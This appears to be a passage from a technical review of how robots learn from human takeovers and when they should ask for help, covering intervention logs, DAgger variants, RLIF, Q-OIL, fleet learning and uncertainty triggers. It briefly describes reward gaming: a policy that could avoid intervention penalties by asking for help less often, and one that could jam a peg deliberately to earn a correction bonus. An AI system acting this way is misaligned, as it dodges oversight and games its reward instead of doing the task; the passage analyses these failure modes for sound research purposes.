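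When both conditions hold, an analyst can get a single answer from selectively labelled data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows this for comparisons between algorithms and human decision-makers, assuming that labels are missing at random given the recorded features and that p(x) stays above some fixed minimum (strict overlap). If the decision-maker saw more than the record contains, the paper's results only narrow the range of possible answers.

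Unrecorded reasons for selecting cases can even reverse a relationship, as happened in a study of heart disease. Doctors confirm acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, with an invasive test that they order only for some patients. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict which of the tested patients would need a stent or bypass from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. They measured how often each model ranked a patient with the outcome above one without it, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients but only 0.381 to 0.478 among untested patients, where they tended to rank those at greater risk as safer.

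This happens because doctors usually test patients with normal-looking ECGs for some other reason, such as alarming symptoms, and some forms of the disease don't show on an ECG. In the study's simulation with fully targeted testing, among patients with the most normal ECGs, doctors test those with a hidden form of the disease about six times as often as those without it. Among patients with the most abnormal ECGs, they test both groups equally often. If 10% of patients have the hidden form regardless of their ECG, it will affect 40% of the tested patients with the most normal ECGs but only 10% of those with the most abnormal. A model trained on tested patients can then learn that a normal ECG is a bad sign.

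The researchers had to use a different outcome for untested patients, serious heart events within 30 days, which could explain some of the drop but probably not all of it. Models trained on forms of the disease that show on an ECG still scored 0.680 to 0.709, while one trained on unstable angina, which often doesn't show, scored 0.310.

The delivery robot's log could mislead a network in the same way. If operators step in at empty-looking crossings only when they hear a siren, most of the empty-looking crossings in the log will be dangerous. A network trained on the log might stop the robot at empty crossings and send it across busy ones.

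### What makes a person step in

Having someone watch the robot raises h(x), and so p(x), for cases where the robot is confident, but how much depends on what the person notices. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied this with eight participants who were already familiar with controlling robots remotely. Each supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three manipulation tasks, for a total of 24 runs and about 200,000 transitions. A transition is a single time step, with the robot's situation, its action and the result. The participants watched two camera views and could take control with a 3D mouse.

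To measure what had prompted them, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task, together with a value function, V\*, which estimates how close a situation is to success. If people reacted to single bad actions, the robot's actions at the moments of takeover should have scored worse than its actions at other times. The scores were nearly identical. The difference was in the robot's progress over the previous k steps:

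V\*(sₜ) − V\*(sₜ₋ₖ)

Here sₜ is the situation at time t. People tended to take over after V\* had stopped rising or begun to fall, which makes this difference close to zero or negative. The pattern held for every participant and every task.

Their corrections were not very good. The person's action scored higher than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9% of cases, where chance would give 50%, and about 30% of the takeovers left the robot further from its goal. The scoring method may be partly responsible, since people and trained policies often solved the task in different ways. Someone who starts to grasp an object from the left could score badly under a value function fitted to a policy that grasps from the right. Even so, the paper's training method treats corrections as hints about what to try rather than actions to copy.

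The researchers used this finding to model when a supervisor steps in. The simulated supervisor intervenes with probability α if progress over the last k steps is below a threshold δ, and with probability β otherwise. They searched for the k and δ that best matched the human data, and set α and β from how often people had intervened. The model was fitted to these eight people, and nobody has shown that it would fit others.

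On data that the paper describes as held out, the model detected 61% of human interventions, but only 17.5% of its alarms coincided with one. A rule based on single bad actions did worse, at 45% and 11%, and random alarms at the human rate scored 8% on both measures. Stalled progress is the best predictor of the three, though it leaves most of the timing unexplained. The paper also describes the data used to choose k and δ as "held-out", so the test may not have been independent.

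The study by Teegavarapu and colleagues was small, as they acknowledge, with eight participants and three simulated tasks. They report that participants intervened when they judged the robot to be failing or making too little progress. If participants were instructed to do this, the finding partly reflects those instructions. But it fits with the CSIRO study, in which novices also responded to stalling.

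If people mostly respond to stalls, a human-gated log will contain many stalls and few quick failures. *Mulligan* (2026), a study of robots that learn on the job, shows that even constant supervision can't prevent every fast failure. An operator watched all 1,009 attempts at three real tasks and could take over at any time. Together, the robot and operator completed 98% of them. But when the robot made a mistake that the operator couldn't undo, such as knocking an object off the table, the attempt ended in failure. The log of such an attempt can show what went wrong, but it contains no correction for a policy to imitate.

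Silent failures are even harder to detect because the robot appears to be doing well. A delivery robot heading to the wrong door makes steady progress, and so does a car that fails to stop for a school bus. To notice the mistake, an observer would have to know what the robot should be doing and check that it is doing it.

In *Body and Soul* (2026), an AI called Astra supervises a robot policy from Xiaomi in place of a person. Astra receives an alert when the robot stalls, but it can also step in without one, for instance when the robot drops an object. Only 35 of the 48 scenes that remained unsolved set off the stall alert. Astra's earlier interventions may have prevented a few alerts, but a supervisor who waited for the robot to stall could have missed up to 13 of the failures. Among tasks that the policy had failed alone, Astra rescued 55.6% of those with errors of order or progress, but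 only 30% of those in which the robot had gone for the wrong target. The paper's totals imply that these are 5 of 9 and 6 of 20, so the gap could easily be chance. The low rescue rate also doesn't prove that Astra failed to notice the errors, since it intervened in 46 of the 48 unsolved scenes.

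## How are logged interventions used to train a robot?

The simplest way to train a robot is to record people doing a task (*demonstrations*) and fit the policy to their actions (*behavioural cloning*). This often fails on long tasks because the demonstrations contain few mistakes. Someone who steers a delivery robot down the middle of a pavement produces thousands of examples of driving in the middle and almost none of driving with one wheel over the kerb. When the trained policy eventually makes a small steering error, the robot moves nearer the kerb, where the policy has fewer examples to go on, so its next error is likely to be larger.

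*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how fast errors can grow. Suppose a policy errs with probability ε per step in the situations the demonstrator met, and the task has T steps. A robot that recovers immediately from each error makes about Tε errors. In the worst case, the first error takes the robot somewhere the demonstrations never showed and every later step is wrong too, so the total grows with T²ε. If ε is 0.001, the robot averages 0.1 errors in a 100-step task if it always recovers and about 4.9 if it never does. In a 200-step task, the averages are 0.2 and 18.8.

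An escalation log contains some of what demonstrations lack, namely situations that the robot's own driving led to and how a person got out of them.

### DAgger and its human-gated form

Most methods for learning from interventions descend from DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross and colleagues presented at a conference in 2011. It has four steps:

1. A person does the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recording.
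2. The robot attempts the task with that policy, mistakes included.
3. The person goes through the situations the robot met and gives the action they would have taken in each.
4. The engineers add these labels to all the earlier data, train a new policy on everything and return to step 2.

After several rounds of training, developers keep the policy that does best on separate test data. In the early rounds, a person can also control the robot for a fraction of the steps, so that the robot doesn't spend its time in situations that only a poor policy would reach.

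With enough rounds, the cost of the best policy, J(π), is close to the expert's cost, J(π\*):

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the error rate in situations the robot itself gets into, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the cost of the rest of the task if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When an expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to T. If a single mistake can ruin everything that follows, as when a robot arm knocks its object off the table, u can be as large as T and the advantage over plain copying disappears. Ross and colleagues tested the algorithm on a kart-racing video game, Super Mario Bros. and a handwriting benchmark.

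The third step is awkward for people. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that a driver whose steering takes effect only some of the time, or not at all, gets poor feedback from the car. The driver feels a lag and may overcorrect, which makes the labels worse. In their human-gated version, a person watches the robot, takes full control when it gets into danger and hands control back once it is safe. Only the moments of takeover enter the training data:

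D = {(oₜ, aₜ) : gₜ = 1}

In this formula, oₜ is what the robot sensed at time t, aₜ is the person's action, and gₜ is 1 while the person has control. An escalation log with full driving commands contains much the same data, so this is the most direct way to train on one. The method shares a weakness with such logs, because the person may be reacting to something the robot cannot sense.

The researchers tested the method on a two-lane road with parked cars, first in simulation and also with a real car avoiding simulated obstacles. They began with 10,000 labelled steps from demonstrations and added about 2,000 in each of five rounds. In simulation, the human-gated policy learned faster than policies trained with DAgger or plain copying, as measured by how often each left the road or hit a car. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy had control more of the time. The last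 human-gated round yielded fewer labels than planned because the policy seldom needed intervention, so a log of this kind supplies less training data as the robot improves.

Robot laboratories no longer use DAgger and HG-DAgger as complete systems, but they still collect corrections in the human-gated way, with a person deciding when to take over. HG-DAgger discards everything the robot did on its own, including the actions that made someone take over. Later methods differ mainly in how they use those steps.

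### Weighting the takeover and the seconds before it

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) keeps the robot's own steps but gives them different weights. Its system, Sirius, sorts every step into one of four classes: demonstrations, interventions, the 15 steps before each intervention, and the robot's remaining steps. The 15 steps cover about two seconds, the operator's average reaction time, and Sirius treats them as poor actions because they led someone to step in.

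The weight of a class c is the share of training that the engineers want it to have, divided by its share of the data:

w(c) = P\*(c) / P(c)

Sirius sets P\* to one half for interventions and to zero for the steps before them. Demonstrations keep their original share, and the robot's other steps receive what is left. In a log of 10,000 steps, the weights could come out like this:

| Kind of step | Steps | Share of the data | Share of training | Weight |
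|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 2,000 | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Intervention | 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Just before an intervention | 500 | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Robot's other steps | 6,500 | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |

Training then minimises the average of −w(c) log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the logged action a in situation s. This term is large when the policy gives a logged action a low probability, and the weight w(c) makes an intervention count five times as much as a demonstration.

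The team tested Sirius on two simulated tasks and on two real-arm tasks, inserting gears and packing coffee pods. Compared with the best earlier methods, it raised success rates by 8% in simulation and 27% on the real arm. Each real-arm success rate comes from one training run and 32 trials, so a rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. In simulation, the policy did best when interventions made up half of the training, and it did worse if any class lost its special weight.

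These were laboratory sessions with a single operator per task, and the right length for the 15-step window depends on that person's habits. The novices in the CSIRO tunnel study stepped in early, so their windows might contain good driving. If an operator waits for the robot to free itself, the trouble may start long before the window. A weight of zero also only removes the bad actions from training, without teaching the policy to avoid them.

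Liu and colleagues limited the memory to 500 episodes, although one simulated task had produced more than 3,000 and the other more than 1,600. When they discarded the episodes with the fewest interventions first, the policy did as well as with all the data, or better, and training converged twice as fast. However, a company that followed this rule would delete the trips on which nobody helped, which contain its robots' confident errors.

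### Learning from the steps where nobody stepped in

If a person is watching and does nothing, the robot's action was probably acceptable. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) bases a training method on this idea, using a model of when people intervene. Its example is a household robot whose hand is moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter. The owner is likely to step in if the jar is glass and less likely to if it is plastic. The decision depends on what the owner expects the robot to do and how bad the result would be.

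In the model, the person compares their own action with what they expect of the robot. Leaving out an average over the actions the person might choose, the probability of a takeover is

P(takeover | s) = Φ(Q(s, a_person) − Q(s, a_expected) − c)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, c is the effort of intervening, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the person's action is worth 2 more than the robot's and the effort is 1, the probability that the person intervenes is Φ(1), or 84%. If the two actions are equally good and the effort is still 1, it is Φ(−1), or 16%.

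Nobody knows the true values, so the method assumes that people choose better actions with exponentially higher probability. A difference in value then equals a difference in log probability, which the policy network can supply. A second network, the *mental model*, stands for what the person expects the robot to do. Training adjusts both networks with the loss

J = ½J₁ + ½J₂

where J₁ measures how badly the model predicted *whether* the person would step in at each step, and J₂ how badly the policy predicted *what* the person did after stepping in. Suppose the model gave a takeover a probability of 84% and the person did nothing. The penalty in J₁ is −ln 0.16, or 1.83. Had the model said 16%, it would have been 0.17. One way for training to reduce the larger penalty is to raise the probability that the policy gives to the action the person expected and let pass. In this way a step without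 any human label still changes the policy.

MILE matched or outperformed HG-DAgger, Sirius and other methods on four simulated tasks after 5 to 15 episodes. But the simulated supervisor stepped in according to MILE's own model of when people take over, which gave the method an advantage. The test with a real person is more informative. A robot arm had to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole, starting from a policy that could not complete the task. The arm trained with MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three attempts each, while the other imitation methods improved little. In a separate laboratory study with ten participants, MILE's model predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural network.

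Two of the model's assumptions are doubtful. It is based only on the current situation, but Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people respond to a lack of progress over many steps. It also assumes that people know what the robot is about to do, and a new operator may not.

A more basic condition for using a commercial log is that someone was watching the robots. In a driverless taxi fleet that nobody watches, the method would count each confident error as an action a person had approved.

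### Takeovers as penalties

Noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment instead of learning to avoid getting so close.

Their method uses *reinforcement learning*, which trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible over time. Engineers normally have to define a reward for each task, and this is hard for something like unfolding a cloth. RLIF takes it from the interventions:

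rₜ₋₁ = −1 if a person takes over at time t, and 0 otherwise

The penalty goes to the robot's last step before the takeover, and during training it spreads back to the earlier steps that made a takeover likely. The person's actions also go into the data, but the policy does not have to copy them, so it can end up performing better than that person.

In simulation, a robot trained with RLIF could outperform its supervisor. On a task in which a one-legged robot hops forward, one supervisor scored about 15 when controlling the robot directly, on a scale where a reference expert scores 100. With this supervisor, RLIF reached 108, HG-DAgger 25 and DAgger 20. When the supervisor intervened at random moments instead, RLIF's score fell to 75. On a walking task with a supervisor that scored about 20, the same change reduced RLIF's score from 103 to 19. RLIF's advantage was smaller with good supervisors,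 and in one such case a version of HG-DAgger did slightly better.

These supervisors were programs that controlled the robot badly, but most of them judged its actions with a separate and often much better value function. When the researchers made this judgement worse, the trained policies got worse too. A human operator then supervised a laboratory arm as it fitted a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. The arm succeeded every time after six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes in total. After seven rounds of training on another task, it unfolded a cloth with 95% success.

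The reward doesn't penalize mistakes that nobody notices, such as a delivery to the wrong door. With robot-gated help, if the policy also controls when to ask and each request brings an operator and a penalty, the policy can earn more reward by asking less often without driving any better.

### A bonus for corrected steps

With RLIF, a policy learns what to avoid but gets little guidance on what to do instead. When Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise simulated arms on two tasks, RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps available. HG-DAgger made some progress but copied people's poor corrections too closely. The team's own method, Q-OIL, keeps the usual reward for completing the task and adds a bonus for every step that a person controlled.

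It is difficult to keep the bonus from rewarding the mistake that led to the correction. Reinforcement learning often uses a *critic*, a network that estimates how much reward will follow an action. Its training target is the reward for the current step plus the next step's estimated value multiplied by a discount just below 1. Each step's estimate therefore depends on the estimate for the next step, so a bonus at one step also raises the estimates for earlier steps.

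Suppose a robot arm has to put a peg into a hole. In step 1, it jams the peg against the edge. In step 2, a person takes over and frees the peg. In step 3, the arm inserts the peg and earns a reward of 1. If the arm had lined the peg up properly in step 1, it could have gone straight to the insertion. Assume that the discount is 0.9, the bonus is 0.5, and the robot can repeat the person's correction.

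| Action | Task reward only | One critic with the bonus | Q-OIL's optimistic critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3: insert the peg | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 2: free the peg, as the person did | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Step 1: jam the peg | 0.81 | 1.26 | 0.81 |
| Step 1: line it up properly | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With a single critic, freeing the peg is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, so jamming it is worth 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26. Lining it up properly is worth only 0.9, so the robot would learn to jam the peg in order to free it.

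Q-OIL prevents this with two critics. The *task critic* knows only the task reward and produces the first column of numbers. The *optimistic critic* adds the bonus to the current step but takes the value of the next step from the task critic:

Q_optimistic target = task reward + bonus + 0.9 × Q_task(next step)

Freeing the peg is still worth 1.4. Jamming it is worth only 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because the task critic's value for the next step does not include the bonus. The policy learns to choose actions that the optimistic critic scores highly, and a small extra term, weighted at about 0.1, draws it towards the person's actions. As the robot needs less help, corrected steps become a smaller share of the training data and the bonus has less effect.

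In simulation, the success rate with two critics stayed about the same for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while with one critic it fell as the bonus grew. On three tasks with a real arm, including unbuttoning a shirt, Q-OIL's success rate was 10 to 50% higher than that of competing methods, and it needed almost 30% less human effort.

Teegavarapu and colleagues also used the method to improve a large pretrained policy on a two-armed robot, and compared it with a version that had no bonus. The robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of 30 attempts with the bonus and in none without it. People took over 17 times during training with the bonus and 36 times without it. On a second task, pouring coffee beans from a test tube, the success rate was 70% with the bonus and 30% without it, but each version had only ten attempts, so the difference could be due to chance. All the data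 came from laboratory sessions at a table, and one person supervised all the training on the single-armed robot.

### Many robots, few operators

In all of these experiments, each robot had its own supervisor. A company with thousands of robots has to decide which robot gets the next free operator, and that decision also determines which situations receive labels. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of methods for making this decision. At each time step, software gives every robot a priority score and sends free operators to the robots with the highest scores. An operator stays with a robot for a minimum time to avoid constant switching. All the robots share one policy, which learns from everything the operators do.

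The team's own scoring rule puts stuck robots first, then those whose policy is uncertain, then those at risk of getting stuck. During an initial period, however, it leaves stuck robots where they are, because freeing a robot teaches the policy nothing and a weak policy will soon get it stuck again. The operators' time is better spent on driving that the policy can learn from.

To compare the rules, the team defined *return on human effort*. For M operators and N robots, it is

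(M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

Suppose ten operators help 100 robots, which complete 5,000 tasks while the operators work for 400 units of time. The return is (10/100) × 5,000 / (1 + 400), or about 1.25. If the robots completed as many tasks with half the help, the return would be about 2.5.

With 100 simulated robots and ten simulated supervisors, Hoque and colleagues' rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. It was less successful when a robot hand had to turn a cube. The robots dropped the cube more often than under other rules, possibly because quick resets gave them more chances to drop it. The advantage was small in a physical test with four block-pushing arms and two people helping over the internet. The team suggests that uncertainty is a poorer guide to when a robot needs help if the supervisors are real people. When two pushes are equally good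 and people vary between them, the policy stays uncertain even though it needs no help.

The paper cites Waymo, Zoox and Amazon as companies whose robots call for remote help, but uses no data from them. It assumes that operators are equally skilled, understand each situation perfectly and can switch between robots instantly. Under its rules, a robot with a priority of zero gets no help even when an operator is idle. Situations that give a robot zero priority therefore have an escalation probability of zero, and the shared policy never receives corrections for them.

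### Corrections in large pretrained policies

Since 2025, much of this work has moved to *vision-language-action models*, large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. Developers first train them on demonstrations from many robots and tasks. According to the company Physical Intelligence, getting a robot to succeed about half the time with demonstrations isn't hard, but getting it to succeed every time at human speed is very hard.

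*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's method, Recap, which also trains on corrections and the robot's own practice. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure. A value function then learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for attempts that fail. Suppose it predicts 100 remaining steps and, after the robot takes 50 more steps, predicts 30. The robot has made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50, so its *advantage*, the amount by which it did better than expected, is 20.

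Recap marks each action as good or bad, depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold, and gives the policy this mark as an extra input during training. When the robot is working, the input is always set to "good". Sirius gave all of the robot's ordinary steps the same weight, while Recap scores them individually and also learns from the bad ones.

Recap marks all corrections as good without using the value function. Like DAgger, it assumes that the person is right. Q-OIL's finding that about 30% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal casts doubt on this assumption, though Recap's operators are experts and may do better. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that people's corrections are not always the best possible and that a takeover can disrupt the task. They think corrections help with large mistakes and with finding solutions that the robot would not try by itself, but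 that the robot's own attempts are needed for the rest.

Each round of training on assembling cardboard boxes used 600 attempts without help and 360 with interventions. After two rounds, the robot folded and labelled about 90% of boxes within ten minutes. On the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, Recap more than doubled successes per hour compared with training on demonstrations and cut the failure rate by about half.

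It is hard to say how much of this came from the corrections. The laundry policy got worse when the team left out the robot's own attempts and kept the demonstrations and corrections. Without any corrections, successful T-shirt folds per hour rose by 50%. In another test, the robot learned to fold shirts with the collar facing up and succeeded 97% of the time after 1,200 attempts of its own. The team reports that the value of corrections varies by task and that a combination usually works best.

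Of these experiments, Recap's come closest to commercial service. The robot made espresso for 13 hours, folded laundry in a home new to it and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. But the training data came from organised attempts that people scored, not from a log of customers' use of the robots. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts the method to humanoid robots for shops, again with a mixture of demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own runs.

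Recap collects a batch of attempts, retrains the policy and repeats, but a fleet can also learn continuously. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, ran 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, from restocking groceries to brewing tea, with one shared policy. The robots sent their attempts, including any interventions, to a central system that kept updating the policy and sending it back. The reward was 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. The policy reached an average success rate of 95%, typically after a few hours of practice, and improved most on tasks that take three to five minutes. The researchers chose the tasks themselves, so the data again came from an experiment rather than a customer's log.

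A distributional value function predicts a range of outcomes for each action instead of a single average. This is needed for fleet data because the same action can turn out very differently on different robots. An unusual grasp that works in one attempt out of ten has a low average value, so a method that uses only the average may drop it. With the whole range, the method can keep the grasp and learn when it works.

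Some fleets learn without corrections. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which covers 96 robots, operators only reset the scene and record whether each attempt succeeded, so the policy learns only from the robots' own actions. A delivery company could not get such data from its escalation log alone, because someone would also have to judge whether the trips without help requests succeeded.

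## What does active learning say about asking when unsure?

People don't have time to check every trip on which a robot didn't ask for help, because a fleet makes far too many. *Active learning* is the branch of machine learning that studies which cases to check. The learner, a training program, starts with many unlabeled examples and picks the ones a person should label.

Choosing which points to label can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives the example of points on a line, where every point to the left of an unknown boundary is labelled "no" and every point to the right is labelled "yes". Getting the error down to about one in a million takes roughly a million labels if the points are chosen at random, but only about 20 if the program picks the middle point, then the middle of the half that still contains the boundary, and so on.

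Real data rarely allow such a neat search, so the usual shortcut is to ask about the examples where the current model's confidence is lowest. A robot's confidence trigger works in much the same way.

### Three measures of doubt

Suppose a network gives each possible action a probability, and call the largest p₁ and the second largest p₂. There are three common rules for choosing what to ask about:

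- *Least confidence*: ask where 1 − p₁ is largest.
- *Margin*: ask where p₁ − p₂ is smallest.
- *Entropy*: ask where −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, the spread of the probabilities measured in bits, is largest.

Suppose a delivery robot meets two scaffolds and can pass each one on the left, pass it on the right or wait. The rules for choosing what to ask about select different scaffolds.

| | Scaffold A | Scaffold B | Ask about |
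|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities (left, right, wait) | 0.48, 0.47, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | |
| Least confidence | 0.52 | 0.50 | A |
| Margin | 0.01 | 0.25 | A |
| Entropy | 1.24 bits | 1.50 bits | B |

The margin rule uses only the probabilities of the two leading actions, which are almost tied at A. Entropy uses all three, and at B the robot is quite uncertain whether to move at all. If the probabilities at A were 0.51, 0.44 and 0.05, least confidence would also switch to B. With only two possible actions, the three rules always rank cases in the same order.

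None of the three would pick out a confident error, such as a probability of 0.97 for the wrong action.

### Choosing from a pool or deciding on the spot

Many active-learning methods assume a *pool*, in which all the unlabelled examples are available at once. The program can, for example, rank 10,000 recordings by uncertainty and send the top 100 to annotators. In a *stream*, cases arrive one at a time, and the program has to decide whether to ask for a label on each one before it sees the next.

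A robot on the street encounters scenes one at a time, in a stream, and can't know whether a more doubtful one will come later. It therefore needs a threshold, set in advance, for how doubtful a scene must be before it asks for help. The number of requests then depends on street conditions, as it did during San Francisco's power cut.

A company that stores recordings of ordinary trips can also treat them as a pool and have people label a selection overnight. Those labels come too late to help a robot during its trip, but they can cover cases where it was confident.

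### A learner that never finds its mistake

A learner that asks only about cases it is unsure about can stay permanently wrong. *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) shows this with points in four groups along a line.

| Group, from left to right | Share of the data | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | No |
| 2 | 5% | Yes |
| 3 | 5% | No in the left half, yes in the right half |
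| 4 | 45% | Yes |

The learner has to draw one boundary, with "no" on its left and "yes" on its right. The best boundary is between groups 1 and 2 and mislabels only the left half of group 3, which is 2.5% of the data.

The learner starts with labels for a few random points. If it starts with five, there is a 59% chance that all of them come from the two large groups. In that case, it puts the boundary about halfway between those groups, inside group 3. It then asks about the points it is least sure of, which are the ones closest to the boundary, so every later question is about group 3. The boundary settles in the middle of group 3 and divides that group perfectly, but all of group 2 is on the wrong side. The error stays at 5%, twice the best possible, however many more labels the learner requests.

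This is *sampling bias* in active learning. Group 2 is far from the boundary, so the learner is confident about it and never asks. For a delivery robot, group 2 could be fresh concrete that it mistakes for dry pavement.

One solution is for the learner to keep every boundary that fits the labels so far and ask about any point on which two of them disagree. After five labels from the outer groups, the boundary could still be anywhere between those groups. Some possible boundaries put group 2 on the "yes" side and others put it on the "no" side, so the learner will ask about it. Engineers can't list every neural network that fits a set of driving data, but they can train a handful separately and see where the networks disagree.

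Another remedy is to ask some questions at random. *Active learning using region-based sampling* (Dasgupta and Freund, 2023) pairs each targeted question with one about a random point, because the correct label can change within an arbitrarily small region. In the four-group example, 100 random questions would have a 0.6% chance of missing group 2.

Even a learner that finds group 2 may need to weight its labels to correct for how they were sampled. Suppose a learner limited to one boundary has 100 targeted labels from group 3 and 100 random ones, of which about five fall in group 2 and five in group 3. The bad boundary gets only about five of the 200 labels wrong, while the best one gets about 52 wrong, mostly because group 3 is heavily overrepresented. A learner that only counts errors would therefore keep the bad boundary.

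A learner that asks when unsure can also ask questions that teach it nothing. Dasgupta and Hsu's own method sorts the data into clusters and asks more about those with mixed labels. They point out that this can go wrong if one cluster has 5% minority labels and another of the same size is split 50–50. The second gets ten times as many questions, even if its labels are random and only the first could be improved. Questions about Scaffold A may be similarly uninformative if both sides are clear and operators choose between them arbitrarily.

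### How robots compute the trigger

Many current robot policies produce continuous movements rather than a probability for each of three actions, so engineers have developed other measures of doubt.

*Ensemble disagreement* compares the actions proposed by several policies trained separately on the same demonstrations. The policies tend to propose similar actions in situations with many demonstrations, but their proposals can differ where demonstrations are sparse. If four policies propose steering angles of 2, 3, 2 and 3 degrees, the standard deviation is 0.5 degrees. If they propose −20, −8, 5 and 15, it is about 13, and a threshold of 5 degrees would trigger a request. But policies trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong action.

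Training and running several policies takes a lot of computing. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) uses a single policy and measures how far a scene lies from its training scenes in the network's internal representation. Scoring 500 starting situations took 0.8 minutes of graphics-processor time, compared with 38.8 minutes for one measure based on two policies.

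A *predicted-risk* trigger estimates how likely the robot is to succeed from its current position. It can detect problems that a check for disagreement between policies misses, since the policies may agree on the next movement even when the robot will probably fail. ThriftyDAgger (2021) combines this estimate with a check for unfamiliar scenes and adjusts its thresholds to produce a chosen share of interventions.

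Sirius-Fleet, a successor to Sirius, also bases its alarms on predictions. In *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a *world model*, a network that predicts how a scene will develop, on camera images from many robot tasks. While the robot works, the model generates several possible futures in compressed form. A failure classifier checks them for signs of the trouble that preceded earlier interventions, and a novelty check measures how far the predicted scenes are from clusters of familiar ones. If either raises an alarm, a person starts watching and decides whether to take over.

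The novelty threshold loosens as the robot gets better at a task, so the robot calls for help less often. After three rounds on ten real tasks, the robot and its helpers together succeeded in 96% of attempts, and the robot's success rate without help had risen from 25% to 72%.

The failure classifier learns only from problems that people noticed. In the first round, someone watched everything, but later people watched only after an alarm, so the new labels came from cases the checks had already flagged. A mistake in a familiar-looking scene could get past both checks and never become a training example.

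### KnowNo and its guarantee

Some robots get their plans from a large language model. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built KnowNo to decide when such a robot should ask. In one example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo has four steps:

1. The language model writes four possible next actions, and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
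2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches a cutoff. These form the *prediction set*.
4. If the set contains one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

The cutoff comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that needs calibration examples. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios in which people had marked the correct option. Each scenario's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave that option. In the basic version, a target of 85% means sorting the scores and taking the 341st smallest, because 85% of 401 is 340.85. If that score is 0.7, the cutoff is 0.3. A robot that gives the plastic bowl 0.50 and the metal one 0.35 would ask which to use. The team also makes the setting slightly stricter, so that the guarantee has a 99% chance of holding for the calibration set they drew.

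The correct option will then be in the set in at least 85% of new scenarios, even if the model's probabilities are poor. With a worse model, the sets are larger and the robot asks more questions. This guarantee requires the calibration scenarios to be independent draws from the same distribution as the scenarios the robot will encounter. An escalation log doesn't meet this condition because it omits most cases in which the robot was confident, so a cutoff calibrated on the log would have no guarantee for ordinary work.

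The promise of a completed task also holds only if people answer faithfully, the text given to the model describes the scene correctly and the robot can carry out its plan. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, the plan was right in 87% of trials, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. When a robot arm sorted toy food with a target of 75%, it completed 74% of trials, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help in 92% of trials.

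Even when the guarantee holds, it is an average over all scenarios. In the earlier example of 10,000 encounters, if operators corrected every escalated error, only the 95 errors the robot made confidently would remain, and the success rate would be 99.05%. That would satisfy a 99% guarantee, even though the robot hadn't asked for help in any of those 95 cases.

### How well triggers catch failures

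Tests from late 2026 suggest that a current policy's own confidence can be nearly useless for deciding when to ask for help. In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) tested OpenVLA, an openly available vision-language-action model, on 100 starting situations across ten simulated household tasks. The model failed in 42 of them. Godwin then compared failed attempts with successful ones, and the failure had the lower confidence in 45% of comparisons. With so few attempts, that is indistinguishable from the 50% expected by chance.

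Godwin then retrained the policy on pairs of moments, one from a successful attempt and one from a failed attempt at the same task, to make it more confident in the successful one. The score rose to 74%, but average task success fell from 58% to 55%. A small separate network, given the original policy's internal state, scored 64% without changing how the robot behaved. The test was too small to show which approach was better. Both approaches require someone to mark attempts as successes or failures, including attempts in which the robot was confident.

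Keller and colleagues tested a different model, SmolVLA, on the same ten tasks. Their uncertainty scores, averaged over each task, correlated with the task's failure rate at about 0.75, but counting the task's training demonstrations predicted failure rates at least as well. Within a task, the better scores rated a failed attempt as more uncertain than a successful one only 54 to 61% of the time, partly because outcomes depended on chance. In the later round of testing, 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated attempts from the same starting situation, which a score computed at the start can't predict.

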